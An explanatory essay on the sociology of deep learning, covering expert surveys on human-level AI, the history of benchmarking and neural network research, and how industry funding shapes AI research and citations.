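# The Sociology of Deep Learning and Expectations of Human-Level AI

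## What does a sociologist look at in deep learning?

Deep learning is a method of building artificial intelligence (AI) in which engineers train neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training means changing those numbers slightly, example after example, until the outputs are right. Today's leading AI systems are built with this method. Deep learning is also the shared craft of a community with its own conferences, employers, prizes and rankings.

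A sociologist looks at who belongs to the deep learning community, who funds it, how its members earn standing, what they believe about the future of their technology, and how they came to believe it. This matters to outsiders because policy leaders have often deferred to "the AI expert community" on where AI is heading, as *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) points out. Fisher and Severini count computer scientists, technology executives and think-tank researchers in that community, and argue that its members disagree about the future largely for reasons that have little to do with technical knowledge.

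### Some terms

Deep learning works by finding statistical patterns in large datasets. Baum (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, attributes its success largely to the arrival of such datasets and the computing power to process them. Researchers improve deep learning systems by scaling them, which means using more computing power, more data and a larger model. Scaling reliably raises the systems' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites this as one reason benchmarks suit deep learning better than they suit its rivals.

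Human-level AI means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Companies and many researchers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Definitions vary, and some are deliberately loose. Fisher and Severini, for example, mean AI that can "match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of different tasks", and they say they have nothing very precise in mind.

People who survey researchers need a more precise term, and they usually ask about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom coined the term for a survey they published in 2016, available online as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). They avoided "artificial general intelligence" and similar terms because those would have tied the questionnaire to particular groups or opinions. They defined HLMI as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least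 as well as a typical human", though one expert replied that they could not tell what a typical human was.

Later surveys kept the abbreviation but changed the definition. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, used the H for "human" and required machines to outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which unaided machines must be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone actually uses them.

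The wording of a survey question can move the answer by decades. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The researchers surveyed gave a combined forecast of 2042 for the year by which HLMI (in the every-task sense) would have a 50% chance of existing. For the automation of every occupation, the year was 2098. Most readers would take those for nearly the same question, and the surveyors are unsure why the gap is so wide.

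### Three ideas from the sociology of science

*The Matthew Effect in Science*, a 1968 paper by the American sociologist Robert Merton, argues that science rewards scientists mainly with recognition from other scientists, which leads to better facilities and so to more chances to earn recognition. Merton drew on his colleague Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit for a piece of work and unknown ones too little for comparable work. He named this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse about giving to those who already have. He also thought it was useful, because nobody can read everything and a well-known name gets a paper noticed. He cites a finding that any one chemist reads about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals. The same presumably applies to predictions about AI, where a famous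 forecaster gets attention that an obscure one with equally good reasons does not.

In *La spécificité du champ scientifique et les conditions sociales du progrès*, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1975) described a scientific field as a contest for authority, which he defined as technical ability and social power at once. If he is right, nobody can separate the scientific causes of what scientists do from the social ones. When a laboratory tops a benchmark, for example, the score is evidence of skill and may also bring recruits and money. Bourdieu's account fits deep learning badly in one respect, because he thought that scientists tend to have no customers except their own competitors, whereas AI companies sell their work to the public.

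The third idea is a rule of method that David Bloor, a sociologist at Edinburgh, set out in 1976: "The same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs" (quoted in the university course slides *SOCI 325*). Bloor asks for "equal curiosity" about both kinds of belief, and he pointed out that the rule presupposes a difference between them. Critics read the rule as a claim that all beliefs are equally good, which Bloor called a fantasy in *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007). He also did not think that all the causes are social.

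Applied to AI forecasts, the rule forbids attributing the views of people who expect human-level AI soon to money and the views of doubters to evidence, or the reverse. Both groups have teachers, employers, friends and reputations, and both have looked at some evidence. Bloor wanted the rule to cover sociologists too, since their careers may also influence their views.

### How social facts get into a forecast

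Social facts can affect a forecast of human-level AI in three ways, and people often run them together.

A sociologist can look at how forecasters are selected. AI Impacts sent survey invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. Companies that train the most capable systems now publish less in those venues, so the sample probably underrepresents their researchers, as Portfolio reports. This would skew the combined forecast even if every respondent were honest and well informed. The remedy is to survey other people or reweight the answers.

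Social facts can also change what forecasters think or say. Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in the United Kingdom for a doctoral thesis, *Expectations and expertise in artificial intelligence*, and concluded that hype strongly influences AI research cultures, which add to the hype in turn. Surveying more people doesn't solve this problem. If everyone in a field hears the same talk, the additional respondents will mostly repeat it.

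Finally, they can change the world that people are forecasting. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in a coming, transformative AGI creates pressure to build it first. If a company's directors believe a rival is five years away from AGI, they may spend more and hurry, and AGI, if it is possible at all, may then come sooner. Sociologists of expectations study how statements about a technology's future attract money and people. This can happen even if no forecaster has made a mistake, and a forecast that speeds up the work could even be more accurate because people believed it.

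### The genetic fallacy

Suppose that a researcher owns shares in an AI company and predicts human-level AI within five years. The shares go up if investors believe her, but she may still be right, because whether human-level AI arrives by then depends on engineering, money and luck. Concluding that she is wrong because she owns shares would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief true or false merely by where it came from.

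People arguing about AI often dismiss a view by pointing to the motives of those who hold it. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who sorted people with dark views of AI into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists", the latter being executives who would gain from regulation that shut out competitors. Some executives may gain this way, but Andreessen invests in AI, so the same argument would dismiss his own optimism, and neither dismissal would help anyone learn about AI.

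Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains what goes wrong. Finding out that a belief came from an unreliable process, such as wishful thinking or a magic eight-ball, takes away a reason to hold the belief. It gives no reason to hold the opposite, since an eight-ball still gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. To show by its origin that a belief is probably false, one would need a process that was "anti-reliable", meaning one that turns out falsehoods much more often than truths, and those are rare. (A date is harder to hit by luck than a yes or a no. Even so, somebody who throws out a bad forecast of 2031 is left with whatever the other evidence supports, and not with "never".)

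By contrast, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) that learning how people came by a belief is very informative when there is no independent evidence for it. He gives the example of Ouija boards, whose messages stopped being much of a reason to believe in ghosts once psychologists had explained how the players push the glass without knowing it. He grants that origins are irrelevant when independent proof exists. Scientists in Nazi Germany were among the first to link smoking with cancer, but this doesn't weaken the link, because the evidence for it doesn't depend on them.

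These two positions are closer than the titles suggest, and AI forecasts fall somewhere between the smoking case and the Ouija board. There is real evidence about the pace of progress, which anyone can examine, but no proof of when human-level AI will arrive. A forecaster's shareholding matters when readers are taking her word for a claim, but not when they can check her argument for themselves.

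How much does it count? Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a paper on how laypeople should choose between rival authorities, supplies a way to work it out. Call the claim H. The force of an expert's word depends on a ratio:

P(expert asserts H, if H is true) ÷ P(expert asserts H, if H is false)

If an expert would assert H in 80% of the cases where it is true and 40% of those where it is false, the likelihood ratio is 2, and a listener who began at even odds should move to two to one, or about 67%. A second expert with the same record who reached the same view independently doubles the odds to four to one, or 80%. But if the second expert only repeats the first, he would have said the same whether or not H was true, so his ratio is 1 and the listener stays at 67%. Goldman shows that someone who echoes the first expert only some of the time also adds nothing, provided that he is as likely to do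 it when she is wrong as when she is right.

The same formula applies to the shareholder. If she would predict five years regardless of the facts, her ratio is 1, and her prediction is not evidence for or against human-level AI in five years. Her prediction would be evidence against that claim only if her ratio were below 1, which is Klement's anti-reliable case.

A social explanation can legitimately raise or lower the weight we give to testimony, but it doesn't change whether the claim is true. A self-interested motive doesn't always lower that weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) describes models by the philosopher Philip Kitcher in which scientists who care more about credit than truth still help their community reach the truth, as long as it rewards them in the right way. But fear of losing a reputation only restrains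 people who expect to be caught, and it could take years to show that a forecast for 2042 was wrong.

### Who studies this, and how

Sociologists like Galanos share the subject with historians and political scientists, with risk analysts such as Baum, who works on global catastrophes, and with AI researchers who now study their own field. These groups use different methods, and each group overlooks something.

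Interviews can show how people understand their own situation, but they are a poor way to find out how common a view is, and people may flatter themselves. Merton trusted what Nobel laureates said about the Matthew effect partly because they were describing an injustice that benefited them. Some researchers observe people as well as interviewing them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who observed the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Observers can see an opinion spread through a close-knit group, but they can't tell from its spread whether it is correct.

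Historians can use archives to read what people predicted before anyone knew the outcome. Galanos studied documents from earlier periods of AI hype, in 1960–1975 and 1980–1990. Fisher and Severini go back further, to the American historian Henry Adams, who started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and concluded that by 2025 technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". This style of argument is much older than the computer, but inferring that today's version must also fail would be the genetic fallacy again.

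Sociologists can cover far more research by counting papers and citations than by interviewing scientists. *From inference to prediction* (2026) used such counts and found that the number of papers using deep learning and AI has grown faster than scientific output as a whole since 2015 in all four broad domains it covers, while older statistical techniques such as linear regression stagnated or fell behind. This is solid evidence that deep learning and AI have spread, but it does not establish why scientists switched or whether they were wise to. Counts of papers also miss work that companies do not publish.

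Surveys are the only one of these methods that yields a number for what a whole group expects, but that number depends on who answers. AI Impacts got replies from 2,052 people, about 10% of those invited, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited its 272 experts through the organisers' own database, colleagues' nominations and a public form where people could put themselves forward. Of the 826 people whose invitations the organisers could track, 163 finished. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may well worry about it more than those who ignore the email, but nobody can say by how much without some information about those who didn't respond.

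Researchers inside the field can check things that outsiders cannot. *Position* (2026), in which machine-learning researchers criticise their colleagues' devotion to benchmarks, cites work showing that random variation between training runs can be larger than the gains papers report. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites evidence that research is concentrating on a few benchmark datasets from a small number of powerful institutions. But such critics are also contestants in Bourdieu's sense, with their own methods to promote, so a reader should weigh their claims the same way as everyone else's.

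## How did deep learning come to dominate AI research?

Neural networks were out of favour in the early 2000s, but little more than a decade later they dominated AI research. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace the change to how AI researchers judge success. They argue that in the late 1980s the field began to rank methods by their scores on set tasks, and that deep learning later proved the best way to raise those scores.

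Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, including managers at the US defence research agency DARPA who had introduced the scoring, and read archives from the early decades. They also searched about 90,000 papers published in 14 leading AI venues from 1993 to 2018 for keywords belonging to five approaches, and estimated how fast papers on each were appearing. The paper data begin several years after the scoring was introduced, so the evidence for the turning point itself comes from interviews and documents. Many leading figures of the first decades had died, so for that period Koch and Peterson interviewed people who had earned doctorates in those figures' groups and departments.

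### Generous funding and no agreed test

The field of AI got its name at its founding workshop, held at Dartmouth College in 1956, but its founders disagreed about what they were trying to build. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted programs that solved problems the way people do. John McCarthy favoured formal logic, while Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many small, specialised parts. All four wrote programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules, which is why their approach is called symbolic AI. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, thought a machine should instead learn from examples through a network of artificial neurons.

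No experiment could settle who was right, because nobody understood the mind or the brain well enough to say which program resembled it. Researchers demonstrated their programs on small puzzles, but success rarely carried over to larger problems. In a game with 30 legal moves at every turn, a program has 900 sequences to consider when it looks two moves ahead and 729 million when it looks six moves ahead.

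DARPA (then called ARPA) funded AI research anyway. Its policy was to fund people rather than projects, and in 1963 it gave MIT $2.2 million, much of which went to Minsky. Even in the 1980s, its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, quoted by Koch and Peterson, they instead watched the speaker and the other grant-holders in the room for signs of nervousness, including sweating.

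### The perceptrons controversy

Rosenblatt's machine, the perceptron, was the most famous neural network of the period. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the weights. In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such a machine can't do.

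The simplest example is "exclusive or", where the machine should output yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. Either input alone must produce a yes, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t. With both inputs off, the total is zero and the output must be no, so t ≥ 0. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, so the machine also outputs yes when both inputs are on. No choice of weights and threshold can therefore compute "exclusive or". Adding a second layer solves the problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and an output unit produces a yes if the first is active and the second isn't.

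In the usual story, the book stopped neural network research until the 1980s. Koch and Peterson largely repeat this account, calling the networks "dead for decades" after the book. Olazaran contests most of it in his doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), for which he interviewed participants in the dispute.

Olazaran puts the crisis of neural network research in the mid-1960s, several years before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* came out, so the dates don't support the claim that the book caused it. Rosenblatt and others also knew about the limits of single-layer perceptrons, had written about them repeatedly, and were already working on more complicated networks. One of these researchers, Bernard Widrow, told Olazaran that the things Minsky and Papert had proved impossible were "pretty much irrelevant" to his group's work. Minsky and Papert had no proof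 about networks with several layers, only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", which they invited others to confirm or reject.

Even the proofs about single layers could be interpreted in more than one way. Minsky and Papert showed that perceptrons are bad at telling whether the number of dots in a picture is odd or even (parity), which an ordinary computer program does easily. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied that people can't do it at a glance either, and Rosenblatt was trying to model human perception.

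Neural network research did not stop entirely afterwards. Olazaran lists people who continued it through the 1970s, including Geoffrey Hinton, Teuvo Kohonen and Stephen Grossberg, and notes that the research stayed relatively strong in Europe. In his 1973 report on AI for the British research council, Sir James Lighthill gave computer models of the nervous system as much attention as symbolic AI.

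In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran attributes the widespread reading of a proof about one-layer networks as a verdict on all neural networks to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution, with its own funds and lines of authority. Its leading centres, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, had ARPA funding and the best access to digital computers, which were improving quickly, whereas Rosenblatt's machines were partly analogue. In 1976 Newell and Simon counted the absence of specific rival hypotheses as evidence for the symbolic approach, although few people were then in a position to develop one.

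Papert (1988) later conceded much of this. In an essay called *One AI or Many?* he retold the affair as a fairy tale in which two sister sciences quarrel over the money of "Lord DARPA", and wrote that the book had really demonstrated "something much less" than the death of neural networks. Olazaran points out that Papert had reason to play down his part, because neural networks had revived by then. In 1981 Minsky had been happy to say that the book "put a stop to" papers on perceptrons.

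Olazaran draws a stronger conclusion than his evidence supports. He argues that one side's technical superiority is always a result of how a controversy ends, and so can never explain the outcome. This is plausible for 1969, when nobody had a good way to train networks with several layers or could show what they would do. But the lack of a training method was itself a technical obstacle, and the revival of the 1980s owed much to backpropagation, which David Rumelhart and his colleagues popularised in 1986. Backpropagation works out how much each weight in each layer contributed to an error and corrects it accordingly.

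Hardware was an obstacle too. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that neural networks could not have succeeded 20 years earlier because they would have needed unaffordable amounts of silicon. This is one person's opinion, but Koch and Peterson similarly remark that special parallel chips for neural networks were once impractically expensive.

### From AI winter to benchmark contests

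An "AI winter" is a period in which funders and companies lose interest in AI. Koch and Peterson date the first to 1971–1974, when researchers in the United States and Britain were criticised for broken promises. DARPA protected its favourites, and its staff even wrote the military justifications for their grant proposals.

The second winter, in the late 1980s, was worse. Companies had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from facts and if-then rules supplied by human experts. The programs worked on narrow tasks but failed badly outside them. One medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because it had not been given the fact that men don't get such diseases. Start-ups closed and the easy grants ended. John Makhoul, who worked on speech recognition then, told Koch and Peterson that "AI" became a dirty word. Koch and Peterson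 blame the collapse on decades without proper evaluation, but they also note that cheap personal computers were taking the expert systems' market, which would have hurt the business even if the programs had been carefully evaluated.

DARPA now wanted to see what it was buying. In 1985 Allen Sears, one of its managers, proposed a contest in speech recognition, a subject with a dreadful reputation. (John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline.) The official name for Sears's scheme was the common task framework, though most people came to call it benchmarking. It worked like this:

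1. The sponsor chooses a task, such as transcribing recorded speech, and a measure of success, such as the share of words a program gets right.
2. Teams build programs for the task.
3. The sponsor runs each program on recordings that none of the teams has seen, and ranks the programs by their scores.
4. The winner gets the grant, and every team has to explain its method to the others.
5. The next round starts, and anyone can build on the method that won.

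Charles Wayne organised the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon entered a symbolic system with hand-written rules, and BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that estimates from examples which words most probably produced a given stretch of sound. To everyone's surprise, the statistical model won narrowly. The result could have been luck, so DARPA invited five more teams the following year, and the statistical model won easily. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, but according to Makhoul, linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering".

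The people involved knew the measure was crude. It counted every word equally, so missing a "not" counted no more against a program than missing a "the". But researchers had used it to settle in two years the kind of question that the schools of AI had argued over for thirty.

Benchmarks predate DARPA's use of them. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, they first appeared in the late 1950s, were little used in the 1970s and became popular in the late 1980s. In adopting them, machine-learning researchers broke a statistical rule that test data should be locked away so that nobody could tune a method to fit it. They instead put their test data on the internet for anyone to use repeatedly. The institute concludes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked", but that they did.

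### Why contests favour small steps

Benchmarks soon spread from speech to text and image processing, and researchers kept public leaderboards of the best scores. Koch and Peterson report that major machine-learning conferences gradually came to require a record score from papers instead of theoretical novelty, though a record score did not guarantee acceptance.

If only record-breaking benchmark results get published, doctoral students have reason to refine the leading method rather than try a different one. Suppose the record is 90%, and a small change to the method that holds it has an even chance of reaching 90.3%. An entirely different method would start at around 80% and have perhaps one chance in fifty of passing 90% before the student's funding runs out, although ten years of work by many people might take it to 97%. The small change is therefore 25 times as likely to produce a paper.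 Each student who reasons this way improves the leading method a little, which raises the score a different method has to beat.

The numbers are invented, but the worry is old. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* cites Hooker's 1995 warning that when researchers treat science as a competition, they chase small numerical gains and neglect more substantial progress.

For 25 years, however, it didn't make any one method dominant. Decision trees were fashionable in the 1980s and early 1990s, support vector machines (which separate categories with the widest possible margin) from the mid-1990s, and Bayesian models, which reason explicitly with probabilities, in the 2000s. Koch and Peterson say this was because all of these methods did about equally well with the data and computers of the time, and because researchers still valued other things besides accuracy. Pat Langley, the first editor of the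 journal *Machine Learning*, promoted graphs that plotted a method's accuracy against the number of examples it was trained on, so a method that learned from little data could look good even if it didn't set an accuracy record.

The field also became less ambitious. A history in Communications of the ACM quotes Rodney Brooks, who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, complaining that nobody talked any more about replicating all of human intelligence and that researchers had retreated into "specialized subproblems". This narrowing is roughly what one would expect when researchers compete on set tasks.

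### ImageNet and the monoculture

Neural networks went in and out of fashion, as other approaches to AI did. By the early 2000s they were unpopular, mainly because they were hard to train. Backpropagation doesn't guarantee the best solution, so researchers had to adjust each network and start again many times, and every attempt was slow on an ordinary processor.

Faster hardware and much larger datasets changed this, rather than a new theory of intelligence. Andrew Ng and his students showed that graphics processors, chips designed for video games and film effects, could train neural networks far faster. The largest dataset in computer vision was ImageNet, which had 1.3 million images, each labeled with the objects in it. The ImageNet team could afford the labels only because it hired people through an online marketplace, where researchers could pay less than the minimum wage.

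In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had to recognise the objects in photographs. AlexNet, a neural network, won with an error rate more than 10 percentage points lower than any competitor's. Its design was nearly the same as that of LeNet, which Yann LeCun had built in 1989, but LeNet had about 10,000 parameters, while AlexNet had 60 million and was trained on graphics processors. The result suggested to researchers across the field that scaling up would improve their scores, and for the next decade it did.

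In Koch and Peterson's count of papers, work on deep learning took off in 2013. Their graph shows that publication on rival methods then stayed about level while the field grew very fast, so the rivals lost share, and perhaps the students they would otherwise have attracted. Koch and Peterson write that these approaches "effectively faded away", but their count doesn't show that people abandoned them in large numbers.

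Koch and Peterson call the result an epistemic monoculture, meaning a research community organised around a few organisations, one line of research and one measure of success, accuracy. Such a community can make enormous progress with its chosen approach, but it crowds out others that might have developed. They argue that deep learning does worse than its rivals of the 2000s on several qualities that scientists usually prize, because its models are harder to explain, more complex and need more data and computing power.

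In the 2024 version of the study, benchmarking comes first and sets the stage for deep learning. A later version, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a "symbiosis" in which each strengthened the other. Deep learning produced the accuracy that benchmarks measure, and reviewers found it harder to judge a large network by anything except its score because nobody could see how it reached its answers. The later account seems better because it explains why 25 years of benchmarking produced no monoculture until deep learning took off, which the 2024 version leaves largely unexplained.

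Financial incentives then sustained deep learning's dominance, because the companies with the most data and computers had the most to gain from scaling. An anonymous principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power was "the path of least resistance". Scaling was more predictable than seeking an intellectual breakthrough, since a company could count on some improvement even if the gains might shrink.

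### Did deep learning win because it worked better?

Performance, rather than reputation or connections, largely decided the two contests that mattered most. Programs were ranked by how many words or pictures they got right, which made favouritism difficult. In both contests, the winning method was one that respected people had looked down on. Linguists scorned hidden Markov models before 1987, and neural networks were unfashionable through most of the 2000s. If reputation and connections had decided the results, researchers who wrote rules by hand would have won the first contest and those who favoured support vector machines the second.

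But "better" here means more accurate on tasks that sponsors chose, with plenty of data and computing power. Those conditions were social choices. If researchers at conferences had kept asking how many examples a method needs, AlexNet's 1.3 million labelled images would have counted against it. In a contest with a thousand images, it might well have lost. Koch and Peterson say that DARPA picked problems of military and commercial interest, and that later sponsors were often companies. Neither DARPA nor the companies had much reason to pay extra for a simple or easily explained model.

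The early 2000s provide the best evidence for weighing benchmarking against hardware and data as explanations for deep learning's rise. Benchmarking was already well established, but neural networks were still out of favour, so benchmarking alone cannot explain their later success. The difference by 2012 was the hardware and data. Koch and Peterson accept this, saying that deep learning took over without any major intellectual advance because it could exploit graphics processors and large datasets in a way that other methods could not. If that is right, deep learning would probably have dominated any field that cared mainly about accuracy, regardless of who ran it.

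Experts were wrong about neural networks twice, and an approach they neglect today may be the next to succeed. But the history of neural networks is little help in estimating the odds for any other neglected method. People tell it because neural networks came back, and nobody has counted the unfashionable approaches that stayed unfashionable because they didn't work.

The social explanation is stronger for what happened after 2013. Once researchers could most reliably build careers by setting record scores with bigger networks, they had good reasons to stay with deep learning even if another approach might have done better in the long run. Nobody knows whether one would have, because nobody has given a rival approach comparable money, talent and time. Koch and Peterson say the question of whether monocultures produce knowledge better or worse than free exploration cannot be answered. They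 concede that this one has brought AI closer to its founders' dream of general intelligence, through work on commercial tasks. This history does not show how much further deep learning can go.

### Since 2021

Koch and Peterson's count of papers ends in 2018 and their history ends in 2021, just before chatbots made deep learning famous, but they already saw signs of change. A model that answers almost any question is hard to grade with one fixed test. In a popular alternative, members of the public type in any prompt and choose the better of two models' replies. A formula borrowed from chess rankings turns these choices into a leaderboard. The voters presumably care about more than accuracy, but nobody knows what they care about or how well they can judge it.

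After releasing GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI stopped giving academics full papers and code for its models. This breaks step four of the original scheme, which required every contestant to share its method. Meta, by contrast, released its Llama model to the public in 2023. Koch and Peterson think that this gave university researchers a model to work with but no more say over the field's direction, because they still couldn't afford to train such a model from scratch.

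Control over benchmarks may matter more now that more groups build models. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) uses network analysis and simulation to map which benchmarks attract attention, and describes evaluation hubs forming even as the wider field decentralizes. It draws on cumulative advantage, the same mechanism as Merton's Matthew effect. A widely used benchmark attracts more users because they want comparable scores. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that benchmark culture may do systematic injustice to smaller laboratories and marginalised researchers, and that the problem goes beyond a few individuals' bad conduct.

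Not all the critics want to get rid of benchmarks. Iranmanesh and co-authors (2026), in a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML that cites Koch and Peterson, ask what the field loses by concentrating its evaluation so heavily, but they say they are not arguing that benchmarking was a mistake.

These changes offer a rough test of the theory. If a single measure of success produced the monoculture, broader measures should gradually weaken it and lead researchers to reconsider other methods. So far, the leading systems still use deep learning. That could mean accuracy scores mattered less than Koch and Peterson think, or that the chips, data and careers built up around deep learning now keep it dominant even without those scores.

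## Who pays for AI research, and what does the money change?

Governments paid for much of the early AI research, in the United States mainly through DARPA. They still fund a lot of university research, but companies now build nearly all the leading systems.

### From public money to company money

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured industry's growing influence on AI research in a 2023 article in *Science*. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a notice from the institute where two of them worked, reports that companies increasingly control computing power, large datasets and highly skilled researchers. The same group gave its figures in more detail in Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*. US federal agencies spent or planned to spend $1.5 billion on AI in 2021, and the European Union $1.2 billion. In 2019, Google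 spent about $1.5 billion on one subsidiary, the British laboratory DeepMind.

Companies hired 21% of new AI PhDs in 2004 and nearly 70% in 2020. They built 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. At ten leading conferences, the share of papers with a company co-author rose much less, from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020, presumably because a university group can still write a paper on a modest budget.

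The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them (91.6%) without a university partner, and universities built one without a company partner. OpenAI alone released 19.

The research group Epoch AI selects the notable models by hand, based on whether they advance the state of the art, have historical significance or attract many citations. The count is therefore selective, and it probably leans towards models that cost a lot to build. It also varies within the same report, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). The web summary credits the United States with 59 notable models and China with 35, while the full chapter has 50 and 30. But no plausible correction would bring the universities' total close to the companies'.

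Industry dominates the development of AI models, but universities produce most of the papers. Universities accounted for 68.1% of the AI papers published in 2024 and companies for 11.5%, leaving aside papers whose authors' employers are unknown.

### What company-funded papers look like

Some company money funds researchers' work on particular papers. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) compared how often these papers and others are cited. They used the citation database Scopus to collect 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The records go back to 1998, but they concentrated on 2018 to 2022. They left out NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, because they couldn't match it in the database.

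The researchers identified funders from the papers' acknowledgements. One person classified the funders with at least ten papers, counting any that was neither public nor non-profit as a company. A program then searched the remaining names for the same companies. "Big Tech" in the title therefore covers companies of any size. A paper by Google's own staff that acknowledges no funder presumably counts as unfunded.

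On this count, companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. The citations look like this:

| Who funded the paper | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| A public or non-profit body | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| No funder found | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers achieved high citation rates, against 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. They appear to have divided each group's h-index by its number of papers (for company-funded papers, 570 ÷ 4,801 is 12%). A group's h-index is the largest number h for which h of its papers have at least h citations each. The comparison is therefore unfair, because a company-funded paper needs 570 citations to count as highly cited and a publicly funded one needs 893. Judging by the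 medians, which are a better guide, a typical company-funded paper attracts about twice as many citations as a typical publicly funded one.

Gnewuch and Ruas also propose a new measure, the Citation Preference Ratio (CPR), to show whether AI papers cite a group more than its size would predict:

CPR(f) = C(f) ÷ E(f), where E(f) = C × N(f) ÷ N

Here C(f) is the number of citations to papers with funding type f, and C is the number of citations to all papers. N(f) is the number of papers with that type of funding, and N is the total number of papers. If companies fund 10% of papers and those papers receive 15% of citations, their CPR is 1.5. The ratio equals the average number of citations per paper with funding type f divided by the average for all papers.

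By 2021 the CPR of company-funded papers had risen above 1, but papers without funding still had a higher CPR until 2022. This is hard to reconcile with the table, whose averages would give a CPR of about 2.25 for company-funded papers and 0.36 for those without a funder. The two results must therefore be based on different sets of citations.

The evidence that company-funded research is insular is weak. Gnewuch and Ruas took the share of company-funded papers' citations that go to other company-funded papers and subtracted the average share across all three groups. The difference was 2 percentage points. It was larger for publicly funded and unfunded papers, so company-funded research is the least insular on this measure. Its citations are slightly more concentrated by field, however, with 77% going to its ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% for publicly funded papers and 72% for unfunded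 ones.

Company-funded papers also cite slightly newer work. The works they cite are 4.8 years old on average, compared with 4.9 for publicly funded papers and about 5 for unfunded ones. Such a small gap is unlikely to mean that company money makes researchers neglect older work.

### Why more citations don't show that funding works

Suppose researchers write 1,000 papers. Of these, 200 contain a strong idea and will get 100 citations each, whoever pays for them. The other 800 will get 20 each. A company with good taste funds 100 papers, 80 of them strong and 20 ordinary. The averages are then:

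- Company-funded papers: (80 × 100 + 20 × 20) ÷ 100 = 84 citations
- All other papers: (120 × 100 + 780 × 20) ÷ 900 ≈ 31 citations

The company's papers get 2.7 times as many citations, even though its money has added none. If the money instead added 10 citations to every paper it supports, the gap would grow from 53 to 63 citations, and crediting the whole gap to the funding would overstate its effect more than sixfold.

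Separating the two explanations would require comparing papers that were equally promising before they were funded. One could compare grant applicants who barely won with those who barely lost, since their ideas should have been of similar quality, but acknowledgements don't list unsuccessful applicants. Comparing company-funded papers with publicly funded ones is at least fairer than comparing them with unfunded ones, because public funders also pick promising work.

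Gnewuch and Ruas found a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and took it to mean that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations. The correct figure is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%, so they overstate the importance of funding. They do accept that the quality of the research, its topic and the authors' reputations also matter.

### Computing power

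Companies have far more computing power than universities. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) finds that in NeurIPS papers, research groups with company ties reported hardware five times as powerful as other groups did. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85% had no budget to rent more online.

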